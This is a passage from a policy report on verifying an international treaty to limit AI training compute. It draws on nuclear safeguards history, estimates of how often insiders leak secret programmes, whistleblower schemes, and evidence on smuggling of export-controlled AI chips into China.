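Shipping documents helped to expose Syria's cover story. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. Syria cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel destroyed a building there in 2007. Four years later, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

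These failures resulted partly from the rules. The governments that negotiated the agreements did not design them to find secret facilities, and many assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report those. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of a suspicious site, but governments generally considered this appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. The IAEA didn't use satellite images until the 1990s.

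Under the original rule, a state normally had to send the design of a new nuclear facility at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so it could finish most of a plant before declaring it. A revised rule requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. A chip treaty would need a similar rule for data centers, which are easiest to recognise during construction.

### Where the leads came from

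In three of the four countries (Iran, North Korea and Syria), the IAEA began investigating the undeclared facilities mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. The exception was Iraq, where inspectors were using the powers they received after the war. Baker found no country where the IAEA's routine procedures provided the main lead.

Inspectors learned of two nuclear sites in Iran, including the Natanz enrichment plant, from outside sources, but people disagree about who revealed them first. An Iranian dissident group announced the sites' existence in 2002. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis later argued that American intelligence had already told the IAEA, and Baker finds this convincing. Iran itself declared the Fordow plant in 2009, shortly before Western governments made it public, but reportedly only after it discovered that their intelligence agencies knew.

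Baker's count covers only how known sites were discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all secret sites intelligence agencies find. It also has only four cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of discoveries that began with tips could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

The count suggests that a chip inspectorate would depend heavily on tips. Nuclear treaties don't require governments to share intelligence, and Baker describes such sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. An intelligence agency might withhold a tip to protect a source or to avoid embarrassing an ally. Inspectors would still be useful when an intelligence agency already knew about a secret data center, because other governments might trust the inspectors' findings more than a rival's accusation.

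### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq nearly built a bomb, governments agreed on stronger rules, called the Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt alongside its safeguards agreement. More than half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons have adopted it. These states must also report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, some research, and other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice for some visits to declared sites.

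Inspectors may also ask to enter any other location in the country. They first take environmental samples there, for example by wiping surfaces with a cloth that picks up uranium particles. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question unresolved. A state that says it can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors in another way, such as by letting them work nearby. A chip treaty that copied these terms would be weak, because inspectors standing outside a building could not learn whether it contained H100s by wiping a surface.

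The stronger system has no known major failures, but it has rarely been tested. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. He treats Iran as the one known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under the protocol, although Iran denies seeking a bomb. Iran applied the protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021.

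During the second period, inspectors took samples at three suspected places and found man-made uranium particles, which Iran struggled to explain. The IAEA (2025) dates its questions about undeclared activities to 2019. In its May 2025 report on Iran, it assessed that three undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The samples helped inspectors investigate past work and judge Iran's honesty, but they came more than a decade too late to stop that work.

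The protocol doesn't provide quick reassurance about other countries either. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements in force had undeclared activities. The figure was almost the same before the pandemic, so travel restrictions probably don't explain it.

### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect in 1988 and banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Their inspectors visited only declared sites, so the countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for secret weapons.

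In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Baker estimates that Russia had begun developing it about five years earlier. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Only the two kinds of test together showed that Russia was developing a mobile missile with a banned range. The public record doesn't show when American analysts first suspected this, or how long they then spent gathering proof and deciding whether to accuse Russia.

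Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate. Five years after the accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. The United States therefore had time to respond before Russia gained a large advantage, and chose to leave the treaty.

The same delay would probably do much more harm with a secret cluster. In five years, 64 H100s could complete five training runs at the level the draft treaty prohibits. Finding the chips would not remove any copies the state had already made of the models.

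### Lost access in Iran

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is. In Iran, that record deteriorated well before the recent wars. When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, it also dropped other monitoring commitments. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, apparently from later that year, IAEA director Rafael Grossi told his board that Iran had not answered requests for access to monitoring equipment and that his confidence in the record had declined significantly. Iran removed some of the cameras in 2022.

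On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that it did not mean Iran had one.

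Inspectors later regained some access. By February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A second war began at the end of that month. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes a later reporting period in which Iran allowed no inspections. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant.

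In November 2026, the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had not diverted any nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 17 months, although they are supposed to detect a diversion within one month. They also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first attack. They had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

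Governments disagree about who is responsible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country confuses the victim with the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

None of this shows that Iran moved the uranium. In June, Grossi said the widespread impression was that the stockpile remained near Isfahan. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the bombing, but now nobody can check this large stockpile. It is an exception to the good record at declared sites that Baker described in 2023.

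A chip inspectorate that lost access for 17 months could recover part of its record more easily, because each chip is individually identifiable and inspectors could ask to see it again. They would still need other evidence of what the chips had done in the meantime. The attacks may also make governments less willing to join. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes, and a state might fear that a list of its data centers would be used to choose targets.

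### How much the record can prove

If Iran is the only test of the Additional Protocol, inspections under the protocol have caught one violator out of one. Even if Iran were a randomly chosen case, the true detection rate could be as low as 5%. The older failures are weak evidence about that rate, because governments created the protocol to correct them.

Nuclear programmes that nobody discovered are missing from the record. If outsiders had found only half of all programmes, we would know of only that half, and detection would look perfect. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have remained secret. States often want others to know about their weapons, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. States may have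 less reason to want others to know about their AI, since a government could use a secret model for research or hacking without telling anyone.

Nobody can observe how many violations inspections prevented, either. Most NPT members have never been known to seek a bomb, and many would probably have stayed without one even if nobody had inspected them, so counting each of them as a success for verification would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A better test would look only at governments that wanted to cheat and considered the risk of discovery, but what they considered rarely becomes public.

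### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and processing them scatters particles that inspectors can identify years later, but chips have no equivalent. Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and found several that don't depend on radioactivity, including itemised inventories and a database of public information updated twice a day. She thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI soon. She considers compulsory chip inventories much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

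Chips also become obsolete quickly, while a hidden stock of uranium can remain useful for decades. A state trying to match the most advanced models would have to keep replacing its secret chips, but this doesn't help inspectors if the treaty sets a fixed limit on computation.

Widespread civilian use is perhaps the most awkward difference between AI chips and nuclear technology. The IAEA has about 700 facilities under safeguards, and a state rarely has an innocent reason to hide an enrichment plant. AI chips belong to cloud companies, carmakers, universities and many other organisations. An undeclared cluster of 20 chips might be the start of a secret programme, or a careless company might have failed to file a form. Inspectors would have to investigate many such cases, and governments would find it easier to explain away a real violation.

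One difference favours a chip treaty: uranium comes from many places, but advanced chips come from very few companies.

### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, the choice between three visits a year and seven was a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty, which seismology could not have settled. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. A 90% chance would require 45 visits. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, and even a small risk of exposure might have deterred a test, but seismic data could not establish how small a risk would be enough.

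Each visit is more useful when the list of suspected sites is more accurate. In the earlier example of a satellite search, analysts narrowed a million buildings down to 15, of which five were secret data centers. Inspectors who visited three of those 15 at random would have a 74% chance of finding at least one secret data center, and with seven visits they would have a 98% chance. Better evidence can therefore make a small quota of visits much more acceptable.

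Being able to detect violations may not be enough to produce an agreement. Test-ban monitors now have a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the 1996 treaty that would ban every nuclear explosion has still not taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. If it did take effect, an on-site inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

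Better monitoring can also make governments more reluctant to accept inspections. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, the records inspectors need, such as chip inventories and outages, could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power in a crisis. As software gets better at extracting such secrets from routine data, a government may allow fewer inspections even while its rival's analysts are asking for more.

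## How often people reveal secret programmes

A state can't run a secret chip programme without telling some of its own people, and any of them might reveal it, deliberately or by accident. One of Baker's five layers relies on human sources, as do three of the six in the newer design by Baker and colleagues. These layers need little new technology, so states could start using them soon after signing a treaty. However, nobody knows how often people reveal such secrets.

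### Who would know

| People | What they could notice | Why they might not recognise a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fab engineers | Working dies missing from the reports, or an altered chip design | Few of them see both the true output and the declared figure |
| Builders and electricians | Far more power and cooling than the building's stated purpose requires | The state can describe the building as an ordinary data center |
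| Suppliers | Orders for servers, chillers or spare parts | A front company can place the orders |
| Data-center staff | The chips themselves, and the absence of inspectors | They may believe the state has declared the site |
| AI researchers | A training run above the treaty's limit | They can work remotely without knowing where the chips are |

The papers on leading AI models give some idea of how many people a secret AI project might involve. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Tampering at the factory would also involve many people. Someone experienced in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design normally needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

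A state could keep the number of people who know the secret much smaller by giving most workers a cover story. It may also need fewer engineers as AI systems take over more of their work, although it would still need people to build and repair the data center.

### Four ways a secret gets out

Scher and colleagues think members of a secret AI project might blow the whistle because they are afraid of what it could produce. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that contractors and local residents could also come forward. They expect a determined state to respond by keeping the project small and blocking its staff from contacting inspectors.

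Spies work for a foreign intelligence agency, sometimes for years. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, lists their classic motives as money, ideology, compromise (something the agency can hold over them) and ego. Mulligan adds that many AI specialists have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care more about its dangers than about which country wins. A spy can supply documents repeatedly, but the agency may not share them with inspectors.

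In interviews, inspectors question people who have not offered to reveal anything, and look for answers that contradict each other or the records. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The formula for sampling chips also shows how many interviews this might take. Suppose 20,000 researchers have the relevant skills and 200 of them work on a secret project. Inspectors who interviewed 230 at random would have a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the 200. If each participant had only a 10% chance of giving the project away when interviewed, inspectors would need 2,300 interviews for a 90% chance of detecting it. This assumes that the state provides a complete list of researchers and hasn't coached the 200 to tell the same story.

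Lie detectors would be of limited help. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen staff, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that their reliability has not been scientifically established. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. If it were equally accurate in the field, testing all 20,000 researchers would flag 196 of the 200 participants, along with 396 innocent people. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

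People can also give a secret away without meaning to. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that this pointed to a secret bomb project. In 2018, a public map from the fitness app Strava showed where soldiers went running around their bases. A secret AI project could leave similar clues if dozens of chip specialists left their jobs within a few months, or if technicians posted photographs from a town with no known data center. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would protect whistleblowers, but only two would monitor where researchers work.

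### Estimating the chance of a leak

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has the same small chance r of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one leak within t years is

1 − exp(−n × r × t)

Here n × r × t is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−n × r × t) is the chance of no leaks. Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the number of known leaks by the number of person-years (n × t). One leak from a group of 1,000 people in ten years would suggest a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year.

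The table applies the formula to a secret that must last two years. All four rates are assumptions. The first two are close to the lowest and highest figures in the best-known study of such leaks, and the other two are much higher, to show what would happen if people talked more often.

| Yearly leak rate per person | 50 people know | 500 people know | 5,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
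| 250 in a million | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If 500 people know the secret, it has a 90% chance of leaking within two years when about one person in 430 talks each year. Small violations are much less likely to be revealed. Five trusted technicians could run 64 H100s in eight servers, and even at the highest rate in the table, the chance that one of them revealed it within a year would be only 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people.

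This layer has an advantage when the training run is short. Even if the run takes only two days, builders and suppliers could report a new data center during the many months of construction, before any training began.

### Where the rates come from

The first two rates come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He used three American scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave about 4 leaks per million person-years for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 per million for the FBI case. He then used the lowest rate to argue that a faked moon landing involving NASA's 411,000 workers would probably have come out within four years.

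One objection is that Grimes included only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can calculate how often secrets fail without knowing how many have survived. If many have, the true leak rate is lower than Grimes estimated. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. Some leaks also never become public, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which examines the threat from insiders, warns that the best spies may never be found. A government that receives secrets from such a spy has detected the programme, but a historian counting public scandals would record no leak.

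Hagen also objects to the staff totals. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as if they knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the rate would be about 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large totals to favour the secret-keepers. But anyone who applies his rate to a hidden data center would have to count everyone at the organisation, including people who know nothing about it.

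The formula contained a mistake. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that some of the curves fell over time, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. The error affected only cases where the number of conspirators changes, and Grimes fixed it in a *Correction* (2016). Another reader objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three such different cases, and the editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

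The most serious problem for a treaty is the assumption that people leak independently, which Grimes kept in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. People in one project share the same guards, propaganda and fear of prison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state's security is excellent, with a leak rate of 4 in a million per person per year, and a 50% chance that it is poor, with a rate of 1 in 100. If 500 people know the secret for two years, the overall chance of a leak is about 50%. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 99%. Hiring more people barely raises the chance of a leak if they all work under the same excellent security.

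### Secrets that came out and secrets that lasted

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site. In 1986, he gave The Sunday Times photographs of an underground plutonium plant that had been running for about 20 years. According to the newspaper, 2,700 people worked at Dimona but only 150 could enter the plant. One leak in 20 years is about 330 per million person-years for those 150 people, or 19 per million for the whole workforce. Foreign governments had suspected Israel since about 1960, so Vanunu supplied proof and detail rather than the first warning. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

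The closest precedent for a hidden chip programme is probably the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons, because a closed state was violating a treaty on a large scale. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of this work, employed perhaps 30,000 people. It had existed for about 15 years when one of its laboratory directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. His defection works out to about 2 major leaks per million person-years. The rate would be higher if we could exclude the many employees who didn't know what the work was for. Western agencies had suspected a violation since an anthrax outbreak in 1979 but could not prove it.

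The chance of a leak among 500 people over two years would be 0.2% at the Soviet rate and 28% at the rate for Vanunu's 150 colleagues.

The American project to build the atomic bomb stayed secret from the public for about three years, although it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that the project's laboratory town, Los Alamos, appeared on no map and that families arrived there under code names. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others were passing the project's designs to the Soviet Union, and the American government did not identify Fuchs until years later. For a treaty's purposes, this would count as detection by a rival.

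The case of Hussein Kamel fits the formula badly. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had directed Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then admitted its 1990 plan for a bomb and handed over a huge collection of documents that it had hidden through four years of inspections. The formula assumes that every member of a programme is equally likely to talk and equally worth hearing, but Kamel knew far more than most, and he left because of a family feud that no average rate could predict.

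### Protecting a source from the state

Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme that states would agree to in advance. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, so a technician who looks after 2,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed only 1,000. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the state to cut off contact between them. If everybody attends, going to a meeting does not mark anyone as an informant. To protect legitimate secrets, inspectors would ask only questions from a narrow, agreed list, and would use a similar list in interviews.

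Scher and Thiergart propose giving informants asylum and a way to report that works even under intense state surveillance, and holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering asylum to informants' families as well. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up both whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year.

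In a closed political system, most of this would depend on the government under suspicion. It could leave the secret project's staff off employee lists, refuse to let their families travel, or punish anyone who spoke too freely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that important parts of their programme need the state's cooperation. Iraq shows that a formal right to interview people may achieve little. In 2002, the UN Security Council authorised inspectors to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By March 2003, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. After the invasion that month, searches found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the refusals had mostly reflected fear. Inspectors under a chip treaty could not treat silence as proof of a violation either.

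Surveillance is also improving. Mulligan expects AI to make it much cheaper for security services to follow people and search old camera footage, which might let them identify an informant long after a meeting. He thinks some old ways of secretly passing information will still work, such as leaving a memory card in a piece of litter.

Recent laws in more open countries deal mainly with employers. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI workers across the country. These measures would do little for someone who revealed a government's own secret data center, because that person would probably be breaking secrecy laws. A treaty would therefore have to require each state to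 legalize reporting to inspectors. This legal protection would reassure people only where courts can enforce it against the government.

### Rewards and false tips

The usual model for rewards is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, another US bill from 2025, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls.

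A treaty body would usually have no fine to share with whistleblowers, so member states would have to pay into a reward fund. At about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s are worth $310 million, and a reward of 10 to 30% would be $31 million to $93 million. This is a small price for exposing a serious violation. But Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such rewards as bribes for their citizens to betray them, which could make the treaty harder to negotiate.

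Large rewards would also attract false tips. If 100,000 people worked in the declared chip industry and one in 1,000 sent a mistaken or dishonest tip each year, inspectors would have 100 false leads a year to check. Mulligan warns that AI now helps people who invent tips produce consistent stories and convincing documents, photographs and videos. Paying only after inspectors confirm a tip would discourage people who lie for money, but not a state that plants false stories. Such a state could make inspectors use up their quota of visits on innocent warehouses, and make other governments doubt the next report.

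Governments made both kinds of mistake over Iraq. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his story to the Security Council in 2003. He later admitted making it up. Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This turned out to be largely true, but American officials kept citing his defection as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Somebody is therefore more likely to talk than governments are to learn the truth and act on it. Inspectors would need to check each tip against something the informant could not have faked, such as old satellite images or a supplier's records.

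### Why this layer needs a range

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. But *Additional research for Plan A*, which models covert AI projects, reports that members of its team had different intuitions and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

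The historical rates differ by a factor of more than 150, even before we allow for undiscovered secrets, unknown spies and leaks with a common cause. They are too uncertain to support a single detection probability for this layer. For a programme that 500 people understand and must hide for two years, a detection probability of about 1 to 50% seems reasonable, though this is a judgement based on a few cases. The top of the range would require a leak rate about twice that of Vanunu's colleagues, which rewards and regular interviews might achieve in a fairly open country. For a handful of trusted people with 64 chips, the probability is probably no more than a few per cent.

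A state planning a violation can't calculate these odds either. Its leaders would have to trust every engineer, supplier and relative who might learn the secret, without knowing whether any of them would reveal it, as Vanunu did. They could reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but a smaller team would probably take longer to build the same cluster.

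## What chip export controls show

American export controls are the closest thing to a working system for tracking AI chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have been evading them ever since, so the controls provide a record of people trying hard not to be caught, which laboratory tests and calculations can't provide.

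The export control system is much weaker than a treaty would be. Chip owners don't have to make a general declaration of what they hold, so officials have no register to check a data center against. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has few inspectors and no general right to inspect sites in China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can investigate there. China never accepted the controls, and selling a restricted chip is legal there, so the Chinese police have no reason to look for one.

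### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers infer the number from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the true figure could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They considered two smuggling routes and broke each into factors they could estimate from news reports, such as the number of vendors and how many chips each vendor sold in a year.

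The range is wide mostly because the number of chips sold per vendor is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adopts ranges of 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million.

As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. The listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the other sellers had similar amounts, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake. In 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later estimate is 11 times as high.

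Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China through 2025 in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. For the first stage, it added up public allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. For example, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and were a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. If they were a tenth, it would be 1.5 million.

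Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered. It chose this figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. For the second stage, Epoch AI multiplied vendors by sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI combined into 660,000.

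The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the main estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Starts from Grunewald and Fist's figure | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

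The largest figure looks almost five times as high as the smallest mainly because it covers more years and measures computing capacity. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's chip count is only about a quarter higher than Grunewald and Fist's. Epoch AI also assumes that smugglers moved a larger share of newer, faster models, which further raises its capacity estimate.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's result and Epoch AI used some of their inputs. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's estimate also relies heavily on two unproven cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving servers made by Supermicro, which together account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion.

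Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 per chip, the gap would be roughly 100,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

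Purchase records can confirm that restricted chips reached particular buyers, but the confirmed numbers are much smaller. C4ADS, an American research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026).

The amount of smuggling also depends on which chips can be exported legally. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips over roughly the next three months. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. An estimate of smuggling in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to later years.

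Epoch AI's 25% figure is an assumption about how much smuggling is eventually detected, often after the chips have arrived. It isn't a detection probability for a treaty. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments.

### A few officials and many shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects some goods after delivery to see whether the buyer still has them and is using them as promised. In the 2025 financial year, it made 1,786 of these visits worldwide and 54 checks on buyers before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks covered every kind of controlled product. Grunewald's estimate for private auditors implies 17,000 visits a year for the world's stock of AI chips. Even if all the BIS checks had concerned AI chips, they would have equalled only about a tenth of that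 number.

In 2025, BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. One covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Malaysia and Singapore, where many smuggling routes begin. BIS's enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, less than the estimated profits from three reported smuggling cases. The government has since asked for much more money, and BIS says it is rapidly adding enforcement staff.

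The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks by American officials in China and Hong Kong in the 2024 financial year. The United States sent about 1.79 million exports there that year, or about 10,300 for every check. BIS picks shipments that look risky, so its chance of finding a violation should be better than this ratio suggests. But officials choosing from the list of exports to China can't select chips that smugglers divert through Malaysia, because those chips never appear on it.

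The Inspector General also found that BIS had lost track of some of its checks. Of 642 checks approved between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open long after BIS should have closed them, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, officials had failed to put companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. The computer system couldn't send reminders, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

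Skipping 23 of the 642 checks in a random sample would only reduce a 90% chance of detection to about 89%. Leaving an unsatisfactory result unread for a year is much worse, because the violator can carry on even though inspectors have already found the evidence. A treaty body would need enough staff to follow up on its findings as well as collect them.

BIS relies on sellers to do most of the checking, but sellers have limited reason to look closely. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so knowing less about a customer can be safer. Nvidia and its partners do inspect some buyers. Grunewald and Fist describe one order for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, in which a broker rented space in a Malaysian data center in case Nvidia's staff visited. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. A visit during those weeks would have found every chip genuine and in the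 right place, so inspectors would have needed to return later to discover the diversion.

### The gap in Megaspeed's stock

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, five times the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

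The gap doesn't show where those chips went. Some could have been in storage or at sites missing from Nvidia's catalogue, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. The New York Times had earlier reported that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had ties to China.

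The Commerce and Justice departments published their own timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. News accounts of the departments' statement report no findings from the visit, and according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the statement announced no charges. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether companies unlawfully sent equipment on from Malaysia.

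The established facts are therefore that officials found the company suspicious and inspected it. Whether Megaspeed diverted any chips remains an allegation.

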